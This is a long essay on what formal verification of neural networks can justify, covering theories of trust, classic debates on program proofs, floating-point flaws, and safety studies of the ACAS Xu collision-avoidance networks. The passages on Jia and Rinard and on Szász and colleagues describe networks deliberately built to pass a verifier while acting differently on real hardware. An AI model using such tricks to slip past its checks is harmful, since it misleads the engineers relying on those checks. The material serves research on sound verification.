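O'Neill writes that trust becomes redundant when outcomes are guaranteed. *The Moral Weight of Trust*, published by the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA), quotes Baier's similar point that only those with limited knowledge and control can trust, so an all-knowing and all-powerful God could not. The strong claim applies this idea to engineering. If trust means accepting what one has not checked, and a proof checks every input in a set, then someone with the proof has nothing left to take on trust about those inputs.

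In the minimal sense of trust, verification can replace trust, but only for the property verified. An engineer who has verified that fog shifts a network's average steering by less than a set amount knows this and no longer has to trust the network about it, though she still trusts the network about everything the theorem doesn't cover.

Nguyen's account resolves the puzzle. A climber can inspect a rope thoroughly and then stop thinking about it, so checking often comes before trust and makes it reasonable. A successful proof would likewise give the engineer a reason to trust the network more, because she could reasonably stop asking one particular question about it.

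If Ryan is right, nobody ever trusted the network, and the strong claim is trivially true because trust in the component was unnecessary even before any testing or proof. The claim is worth proving only if "trust" has its minimal sense.

The objection that even the engineer has not checked everything does little damage to the strong claim. She takes her eyesight, her memory and her computer's arithmetic for granted, and *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that a basic trust in such things comes before any justified belief. If so, no proof could remove all trust. But people need this kind of trust even for everyday tasks such as reading a bus timetable, and it is not trust in the component.

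### The passenger and the experts

The passenger is a harder case because she has checked nothing. She cannot read the proof and may not know that her car contains a neural network.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that most people depend on others for most of what they know. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. For such cases, he proposed that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too, even without B's evidence. In *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, Baghramian and Panizza call this dependence on other people's beliefs, and on the reasons they give for them, "epistemic trust".

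By Hardwig's principle, the passenger can have good reasons to believe the theorem. She needs grounds for thinking that the engineers are competent and honest, and that the network they verified is the one in her car. These grounds come from things like the regulator's reputation and the manufacturer's record, not from mathematics, so a better theorem does not improve them. She also needs someone to explain how the theorem relates to her safety, which requires an expert in cars as well as one in verification.

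This supports part of the transfer claim, since for the passenger the proof does replace a question about the network with questions about people. But she already depended on the engineers before the proof, which changed only what they know. She had been relying on a guess the experts shared about how the steering would respond to strengths of fog between the tested ones, and the proof replaced that guess with knowledge.

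### Reasons to inspect and processes that work

Hardwig's principle does not specify what counts as a good reason for the engineer. According to *internalism*, a traditional view, whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. For example, a person is justified in believing a theorem if she can go through the proof and see that each step follows.

Some institutions have built this demand into their procedures. Adam's *Trusting Computers Through Trusting Humans* describes a military aircraft company whose engineers used an automatic code generator to produce flight software. The quality standards required people to walk through and inspect the code, which was impossible with code of this kind. The engineers never reconciled the standards with the generated code.

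The main alternative is *reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain how the process works. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted this to computer simulations. A computation is opaque to someone who lacks access to its steps and cannot survey them all, and most scientific computing is opaque to everyone. If justification required surveying the steps, nobody would be justified in believing the results. Under their *computational reliabilism*, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it.

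Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, agreement among different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They call agreement among models "robustness analysis", which is unrelated to the robustness of a network. They rate verification and validation above expert judgment because those methods rest on mathematics. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and lists formal methods among the sources of reliability.

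A familiar objection to reliabilism comes from Laurence BonJour, who imagined a man with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no reason to think he has it. His beliefs come from a reliable process, yet it seems irrational to hold them. A passenger with blind faith in a car that happens to contain a well-verified network is in much the same position. Durán and Formanek partly avoid the problem by adding a second step. A researcher need not survey the computation, but she must give reasons for believing that a verification method is reliable. Those reasons will depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

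At first sight a robustness proof serves the internalist, since a mathematical proof is the classic example of a reason that anyone can inspect. That is true of a two-neuron example worked by hand. In a realistic run, a verifier may split the problem into far more cases than anyone could read, and then report "proved" without writing the proof down. The engineer believes the report because the verifier is sound, which is a reliabilist justification. Yet she can inspect the argument for its soundness, for instance why two straight lines always enclose a ReLU. Her position therefore fits Durán and Formanek's two steps closely. A written proof and a small program to check it would reduce what she has to accept without inspection, but she would still be relying on a program. (Whether such a proof can justify beliefs about a physical machine is a separate and older dispute.)

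A sound verifier justifies the belief that the network has the verified property. The belief that the network steers well is justified only if the network itself is a reliable process. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, can provably give the same answer across small changes to an image and still be wrong. A robustness proof is one indicator of the network's reliability, alongside tests and experience on the road.

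The two kinds of evidence also cover different failures. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, says that the theory allows occasional errors if an algorithm is reliable overall. A robustness proof rules out all violations inside the verified set, but doesn't show how often the car will leave that set. This makes the generality problem, an old difficulty for reliabilists, a practical one. Any single output belongs to many processes, such as "steering in verified fog", "steering in fog" and "steering on public roads", and each can have a different error rate. The proof establishes the rate only for steering in verified fog, while the passenger cares about the rate on public roads.

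Under either theory, the proof doesn't explain why the car turned left. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) distinguishes motivating reasons, which explain why an agent acted, from normative reasons, which justify the act. A bound on the steering doesn't identify what in the image led to the turn, and it justifies the turn only if staying within the bound was the right thing to do.

### A robustness property as a contract

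In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define trust in a way that seems well suited to verified properties. They build on Hawley's idea of commitment and hold that people always trust an AI system with respect to some *contract*, which should be explicit. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does. The contract can be accuracy, privacy, fairness or robustness. The machine doesn't need to have intentions, and the developer is obliged to honour the contract.

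A robustness property is about as explicit as a contract can be. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an evaluation method should let a system pass only if it can keep the contract. A sound verifier does this for the network it analysed.

The first of two difficulties is that an engineer who is certain of the proof cannot trust the network to keep this contract. Jacovi and colleagues hold that a person who perceives no risk does not trust, and this engineer perceives none because she knows the network will keep it. The earlier puzzle about checking therefore also follows from a formal definition.

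The other difficulty is that the passenger never agreed to this contract. She expects the car to keep her alive and in her lane, and would be surprised to learn that the manufacturer had promised only a limit on the average difference between two steering outputs. The network could keep that promise and still drive her into a ditch, or break it without harming her if the steering moved too far on an empty road. Jacovi and colleagues warn about users who assume a contract that the developer never meant to uphold, and a certificate with the word "robust" on it encourages that mistake. A robustness property can therefore be a contract between the verification team and the engineers who build the rest of the car, who know what it covers and can design around its limits, but it is a poor contract to offer the public.

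Jacovi and colleagues also propose a test of whether someone's trust in a system is *warranted*, meaning that the system's trustworthiness causes it. An evaluator measures how much the person trusts the system, secretly makes the system worse, and measures the trust again. If the trust has not changed, it was unwarranted. They give the example of a user who trusts a program because of its polished interface.

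If a manufacturer replaces a verified steering network with an unverified one, an engineer who reruns the verifier will notice. A passenger will notice only if somebody withdraws the certificate and the news reaches her, so whether her trust is warranted depends on inspectors, regulators and journalists as well as on the network. If the certificate is a dashboard label that stays in place whatever happens to the software, her trust is unwarranted, even if the new network is as robust as the old one.

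## Whether a proof about a program can justify belief about a machine

A verifier proves a theorem about a mathematical function, but a car relies on a physical chip to compute that function. Computer scientists were arguing about whether such a theorem can justify beliefs about a machine long before anyone verified a neural network. In 1969 Tony Hoare, who had devised a logic for reasoning about programs, looked forward to proofs that a program, the compiler that translates it into machine instructions, and the hardware were all correct. People could then rely on the results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", as Communications of the ACM later quoted him. His critics objected to different parts of this vision, and their arguments also apply to robustness proofs.

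### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program proofs could not increase anyone's confidence in a program:

1. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate it, generalise it and use it.
2. A proof that has not been through this process gives little reason for belief, because mathematicians often make mistakes.
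3. Proofs about programs cannot go through it, because they are too long and dull for anyone to read.
4. So they give little reason to believe that a program works.

To support the second premise, they described an American and a Japanese team of topologists who had proved contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese team reconsidered only after a third team's proof agreed with the American result.

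Leslie Lamport replied in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, a set of letters in the same magazine, that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, whatever people think of it. He compared programmers who only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could only try out a theorem on diagrams. This is a good argument for proving things, but it doesn't answer De Millo and colleagues' question of how anyone can know that a proof too long to read is correct.

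Maurer answers that question better in another letter. People trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and Maurer hoped they could trust verifiers in the same way. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, adds that a verifier is a single program, so if it is widely used, checking it is worth a great deal of human effort. The social process can then apply to the verifier instead of to each proof. VNN-COMP already works a little like this, because rival verifiers attempt the same problems and are penalized heavily for wrong answers.

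Some mathematicians have also turned to machines to check proofs. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After three years, the reviewers believed the proof but could not check all of its computer calculations, so Hales started a project to have a computer check the whole argument formally. Such developments did not persuade De Millo and Lipton, who still defended their paper at a 2021 event described in Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper*.

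They were right that people cannot read these proofs. But by Hardwig's principle, people can have good reasons to believe a proof they haven't read, so their conclusion doesn't follow.

Another of their objections, that a proof might not carry over even to a program that differs by a single line, applies better to networks than to ordinary programs. Maurer replied that most of the proof would carry over, because programmers build programs from subroutines with their own specifications, and the proofs of unchanged subroutines still hold. A trained network has no such parts, so none of the old proof holds after retraining. But engineers can run the verifier again, which is much less work than writing a new proof by hand.

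De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so any failure is a disaster. They cited Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because verified programs should not have any. Engineers would repeat this mistake if they proved a runway-alignment network robust and then removed the filter that rejects unfamiliar images.

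### Theorems about physical things

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. He pointed out that "program" can mean either an abstract structure or something physical in a computer's memory that causes the machine to act. In his view, deduction gives certainty only about abstract structures, and people can learn what a physical system will do only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform on a real computer, and that a completely reliable guarantee "is not even a theoretical possibility".

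In *Editorial Process Verification*, a 1989 letter to Communications of the ACM, ten researchers, including Nancy Leveson, objected that Fetzer was attacking a straw man because nobody in the field promised absolute certainty. Fetzer answered that Hoare had. Both sides were partly right. Hoare's best-known statement is that people can in principle deduce the consequences of running a program "in any given environment", which makes the claim conditional. But McCarthy described the field's goal as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases, which suggests considerable faith in proofs about machines.

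The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), replied that program verification is a branch of applied mathematics. Applied mathematicians prove theorems about a model of some physical thing, and if the model fits closely enough, the theorem corresponds to a fact about the thing. Barwise called confusing the model with the thing the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought computers are easier to model than most things because people build them and know how they work. In a later online discussion, Fetzer said he had always accepted that verification could exist as applied mathematics, so by then the two sides were close to agreement.

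Barwise's reply amounts to treating the result as a conditional:

if A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are all true, then the machine has property P.

A mathematical proof can show that a machine will behave as specified if certain assumptions hold, such as that the chip adds correctly and the compiler preserves the program's meaning. Experience has to support those assumptions. Fetzer's premises are correct, and they refute anyone who claims to be certain about a machine. They don't show that a proof is useless, because a belief can be justified without being certain. No one can prove that a rocket will obey Newton's laws tomorrow, but Paulson points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that those laws were accurate enough to land people on the Moon.

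Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives a simple refutation of Fetzer's claim that absolute verification is impossible. Every program on every machine provably meets a specification that is true whatever happens. However, such a specification rules nothing out, so meeting it is no reason to rely on a machine.

Conditional proofs are valuable because tests reveal less about software than about most physical things. Paulson notes that an experienced driver can judge from a short drive how a car would cope with a steep hill. He also imagines a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Software can fail in this way, on a specific input that few testers would think to try. A proof that covers every input reduces the engineer's worries to a list of assumptions, which she can investigate one at a time.

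In *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (2025), Paulson rejects the common belief that verifying a program teaches people nothing until the proof is finished and everything once it is. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof of correctness, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations that it doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether its functions do what they intended. Paulson also cites researchers who found bugs only in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified compiler.

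### The model and the moon

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that a proof that the system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

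Smith's premise is that every program relies on a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. Programmers write the specification in terms of the same model. A proof shows that the program and the specification are compatible, which Smith would call "relative consistency" rather than correctness. The machine acts in the real world, including the parts the model omits, so a proof cannot show that the machine will do what people want. The designers of the missile warning system that mistook the rising moon for an attack had not thought of the moon, and they would probably not have mentioned it in a specification either.

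A specification can also be wrong when the model is adequate. Smith imagines a program that, given a number C, must find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

"Relative consistency" describes a local robustness proof especially well. De Millo and colleagues held that checking a program against its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. Local robustness uses the network's own output at one point as the standard for its outputs nearby, so the specification is not independent of the network.

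McCarthy deals with the gap between model and world by separating two kinds of specification, using the example of a program that helps run an airport control tower. The program's *illocutionary* specification relates its inputs to its outputs, for instance by requiring it to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Its *perlocutionary* specification is that aircraft land safely. (The terms come from the philosophy of language, where they distinguish ordering someone to do something from getting them to do it.) Mathematics can settle whether the program meets the illocutionary specification, but safe landings also depend on the sensors, the radios and the pilots' obedience. With a theory of these, someone might prove that meeting the first specification ensures the second, but the proof would be only as reliable as the theory.

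Barwise largely agreed with Smith. He wrote that modelling a computer, or even the solar system, is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a system's users and surroundings. Smith's central premise, that no proof can establish that a model fits the world, therefore still stands. Smith added that simulations cannot establish it either, because people build simulators from models too. This applies to the steering networks, whose foggy images all came from a simulator. Proofs are still useful, and Smith accepted them as insurance on top of experience in real use.

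Learned components make it harder to get from a proof about a program to a justified belief about a machine. The inputs to McCarthy's control tower program have meanings, such as "the runway is clear", so engineers can check whether the sensors report them correctly. A steering network instead takes pixel values as inputs, so the verified set of inputs has to serve as a model of everything the camera might see, and a small region around one photograph is a very poor model of that.

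### The trusted base of a verified network

McCarthy listed what could still be wrong after someone had verified a program: the machine, its manual, the compiler, the verifier and the specification. The list of things that must be trusted is somewhat longer for a verified network.

| Item | What has to be true | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The property rules out the outputs that would be dangerous | Hazard analysis, expert review |
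| Verified set and sensor model | The set contains the inputs that the sensors will deliver | Recordings from real sensors, monitoring in operation |
| Network file | The verifier and the vehicle use the same weights and operations | Comparing the files, defining the file format precisely |
| Verifier | Its method is sound and its code follows the method | Written proofs, a separate proof checker, a proof about the code |
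| Arithmetic | Rounding in the vehicle does not break the property | Limits on rounding error, analysis of the installed code |
| Compiler and libraries | The machine code computes what the network file describes | A verified compiler, tests |
| Hardware | The chip carries out its instructions correctly | Tests, duplicate chips |

Of these items, the proof adds only the verifier, the formal property and the verified set, but it also changes why some of the others matter. Rounding, for example, is normally a minor problem, but it can make a theorem false for the network that actually runs.

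### When the arithmetic differs

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers normally use *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of each operation. This rounding means that the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different chips and libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs.

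*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. With real numbers, SoftSign never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 when x is 15 to about 0.9374999 when x is slightly larger. A proof that relied on SoftSign never falling would be correct for the function over real numbers but wrong for the program.

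Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that floating-point rounding errors can defeat a robustness proof. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier only just reported the network as robust around it. They then searched the verified region and found inputs for which rounding changed the running network's answer. They also built networks to make another type of verifier give wrong results.

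Some verifiers round their own calculations cautiously, so that their bounds always contain the network's exact output. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity point out that these bounds may still not contain the output that a particular chip computes. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

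How much this matters depends on where the network came from. An engineer who downloads one from a stranger should worry about hidden detectors of this kind. If she trained it herself, the main danger is accidental rounding error, which is usually tiny. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the smallest margin after branching was 0.02, more than 100,000 times the rounding error of a typical 32-bit operation on numbers of that size. Jia and Rinard succeeded by looking for cases where the margin was close to zero. Engineers can protect themselves by calculating how much rounding error could build up and having the verifier prove a larger margin.

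A more direct solution is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11 per cent of the tasks and a wrong one on 3 per cent, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For now, engineers can prove much more about an idealised network than about the code that runs it.

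### A certifier with its own proof

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues, which checks the robustness of a network's outputs one at a time. It first computes a number L for each pair of classes, called a Lipschitz bound. If the input moves by a distance ε, the difference between the two classes' scores can change by at most ε·L. The certifier approves an output if

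(winning score) − (other score) > ε·L for every other class.

The method is valid as long as L is not too small, but Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the program certify outputs that were not robust. In one, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged but made the program compute values of L that were far too small. The program then reported that 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the images certified as robust, the researchers found inputs within that radius that changed the classifier's answer.

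The second mistake caused the program to certify any output in which all the classes had equal scores, although the slightest change could break such a tie. The third came from rounding, which turned L into zero for networks with very small weights. McCarthy may have been right that a faulty verifier is unlikely to wrongly certify its own correctness, but all three mistakes led a program to certify other things as safe when they weren't.

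Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They replaced the method of computing L, which did not guarantee a large enough value, with one that does. They also used exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Dafny's verifier proved that every output the new program certifies is robust according to a formal definition.

This proof still relies on trust in Dafny's verifier and compiler and in the definition of robustness. That definition assumes exact arithmetic, but an installed network rounds, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain. The certifier also handles only one simple kind of ReLU network. Even so, it removes a source of error. Mistakes like those in the older program could go unnoticed for years, whereas users of the new certifier mainly need to examine a short specification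 and a widely used tool.

Similar work could strengthen the support for the network file, the compiler and the arithmetic, but no proof about software can show that a camera's images will fall inside the verified set.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious recent defence of formal guarantees is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose that developers of powerful AI systems should provide three things:

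- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may also be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below some limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues in effect accept Smith's criticism and make the model part of the evidence, so that others can examine it. The fog study looks like a small version of this approach, with blended images as its world model and the permitted steering error as its specification. But a guarantee in their sense would also have to cover how the steering affects the next image.

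Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that developers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. The difficulty depends on the task. Engineers have good equations for how a car moves when it steers, but nobody has a model of the human body detailed enough to prove that a newly designed molecule is harmless. Some specifications are also harder to write than others, and "stay in the lane" is much easier to define than "do not harm anyone".

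Defenders can reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities, and that a guarantee holds as long as the truth lies within that range. The system can also monitor for observations that contradict the model and switch to a safer mode when it finds one. This is a reasonable answer for a car that can slow down and stop, if it detects the problem in time, but an aircraft on final approach has fewer safe options.

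The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this approach, in 2024. The verifier is the most developed of the three parts for learned components, but VNN-COMP still tests only open-loop properties, which involve no world model. AI systems that write proofs may make verification less laborious and help people write world models. Engineers still have to check the accuracy of a fog model against camera images taken in real fog.

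## Whether a proved component makes a safe system

Suppose the verifier, the compiler and the chip all work correctly, so a proved property holds for the network a vehicle runs. The vehicle can still crash if the property has too little to do with how crashes happen. Researchers have examined this with a simulated drone that has a collision-avoidance system and with a simulation of the car with the steering networks. In both cases they had verification results for the networks and could also watch how the vehicle behaved with the networks in control.

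### A collision-avoidance system made of 45 networks

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and recommends a manoeuvre. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses the recommendation from a table that scores each manoeuvre in each situation. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also recommends turns. Its table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it in less than 3 MB. These networks were an early prototype. The version of ACAS X that regulators have accepted uses a table, and compressing it into networks is still a research topic, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025).

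Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. Once a second, that network scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

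Guy Katz's team used these networks as the main test of their verifier in *Reluplex* (2017). Engineers had already tried the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The team wrote ten properties, each about a single run of a network.

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
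| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Each proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| 6, 9 and 10 | The advice is consistent within a chosen region | Each proved for the 1 network checked |
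| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network checked |
| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network checked |

Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 without an answer. The researchers later decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement with the table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The team also checked local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in the inputs altered the advice.

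None of the ten properties refers to a collision, so the 130 proofs are not strong evidence that the drone will avoid other aircraft. Properties 3 and 4, for example, require a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, but a turn in either direction satisfies them. Arthur Clavière and colleagues noted in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) that nobody had proved that the 45 networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

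### Searching backwards from a near-collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to supply that proof. They studied the closed loop, in which each turn changes the next input to the networks, and made the drone's task easy. The drone has perfect sensors, flies at a constant speed and follows all advice exactly and at once, while the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe in these. The system fails if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. Sydney Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten such near-collisions would be actual collisions.

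The method starts from the failures:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small groups, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds and the drone's last advice. The first attempt used 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on the rounded values. Discard any state in which the networks would not have given the advice that leads to the near-collision.
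4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (about 11.5 miles), where the system is not yet active.

If every group runs out of earlier states, a system that rounds its inputs in this way is safe. Rounding leaves a finite list of inputs, so Bak and Tran can run the networks on each one instead of computing bounds. If a path leads back to a starting point, they simulate it forwards with the original networks and no rounding, to see whether the original system fails too.

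The search found unsafe cases, usually within a minute. In one, the drone is flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

Another case is more worrying because the system causes the near-collision. The intruder is catching up from behind at 1,100 feet per second (750 mph), while the drone flies at 114 feet per second (78 mph) and is already moving away from the intruder's path. When the aircraft are about 54,500 feet apart, the networks command a right turn and continue to do so for most of a minute. This brings the drone back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft end up 254 feet apart. The starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet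 apart if the drone had flown straight on.

A few seconds before a third near-collision, the network's advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the intruder's direction changes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. A local robustness proof covers only a small region around one input, so it would not cover both. Bak and Tran think the jump from −180 to 180 is the likely cause.

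Bak and Tran did prove that the version with rounded inputs is safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 mph). The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Those speeds are faster than airliners cruise, so the result is of little use for most drones. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a failure of the original system. The proof does not cover the original networks at any speed, although engineers could make it apply by building the rounding into the aircraft.

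Fixing the speeds makes safety easier to prove. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) presents closed-loop proofs for two simplified open-source systems. In the horizontal one, the drone always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger prototype safe in about a minute. Someone who had seen only that result might have thought the prototype was sound.

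### What 1.5 million simulations would have found

In the original evaluation, about one simulated encounter in 10,000 ended in a near-collision, but those simulations included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, so the networks were not necessarily the cause. Bak and Tran removed both complications and drew the starting conditions evenly from the system's whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with the aircraft approaching the same altitude.

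With the aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average, so one batch would probably have revealed that the prototype could fail. In the other condition, all 100 batches together contained about seven near-collisions, and most contained none. The simulations also missed failures at less obvious speeds. With the aircraft approaching the same altitude, the fastest drone in any simulated near-collision was flying at 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a case at 964 feet per second.

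These numbers do not measure how often the prototype would fail in real airspace, because real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and directions. They also do not show that drones would be safer without it. Engineers usually judge such a system by comparing how many near-collisions happen with and without it, and a system that causes a few can still prevent many more. A favorable comparison is a good reason to install a system, but it does not guarantee safety in a particular encounter.

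### Single-step properties that do guarantee safety

A proof about a single run of a network can guarantee the safety of the whole vehicle if engineers derive the property from the vehicle's motion. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, illustrate this with a car that follows another car. Let I be a set of states, here combinations of distance and relative speed, and let A(x) be the accelerations that a safety rule allows in state x. The rule always allows full braking, but it allows other choices only if they leave enough room to avoid a crash. Someone first proves, without any neural network, that no state in I is a collision and that every allowed acceleration keeps the car in I until the next decision. A verifier then has to prove that the network follows the rule:

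for every x, if x ∈ I, then f(x) ∈ A(x).

If the car starts in I, it is still in I after one decision, and therefore after two, and so on for a trip of any length. The verifier proves a property of the usual form, but here that property implies safety because of where I and A come from.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. They considered intruders in level flight and left out "clear of conflict" advice. For two of the eight possible previous advisories, they proved that the networks' advice never leads to a collision from any state in I. For the other six they found unsafe regions, more than 49,000 in one case. In one example, an aircraft is climbing on the network's advice when the network advises it to descend instead, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. A less thorough search with climbing or descending intruders also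 found failures for the two advisories that had been proved safe for level intruders. So single-step proofs can be relevant to collisions, but the networks often failed when researchers attempted such proofs.

### Later repairs

Much of the work on repairing the ACAS Xu networks has targeted the original ten properties. *SpecRepair* (2021) describes a way to remove counterexamples from a network automatically. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) uses 34 networks that violate property 2 as repair cases. Guy Katz's team had judged violations of that property acceptable, and correcting them gives no assurance about the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found.

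Another repair keeps part of the table. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran networks on every entry of the reference tables for two simplified collision-avoidance systems and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system checks the stored answers first and runs the network only if it finds none. The horizontal version takes up less than 5 MB. Its networks alone are right on 99.65 per cent of entries, and with the stored answers the system matches the reference table on all of them.

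This agreement holds only at the table's grid points. The system rounds each real situation to the nearest one, while the original table-based systems interpolate between entries. In the horizontal version, both aircraft also fly at a fixed 200 feet per second. Another team had earlier proved agreement over continuous regions for its own design, but also with fixed speeds. Christensen and colleagues describe their work as a demonstration on a reduced system. Even a complete version would be only as safe as the table it copies, and engineers have to establish the table's safety through simulations and flight tests.

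### From a lane margin to a steering limit

In the steering study, the hazard is leaving the lane. The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car has (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m of room on either side. Ghalan and colleagues had to convert this distance into a steering error that a verifier could check.

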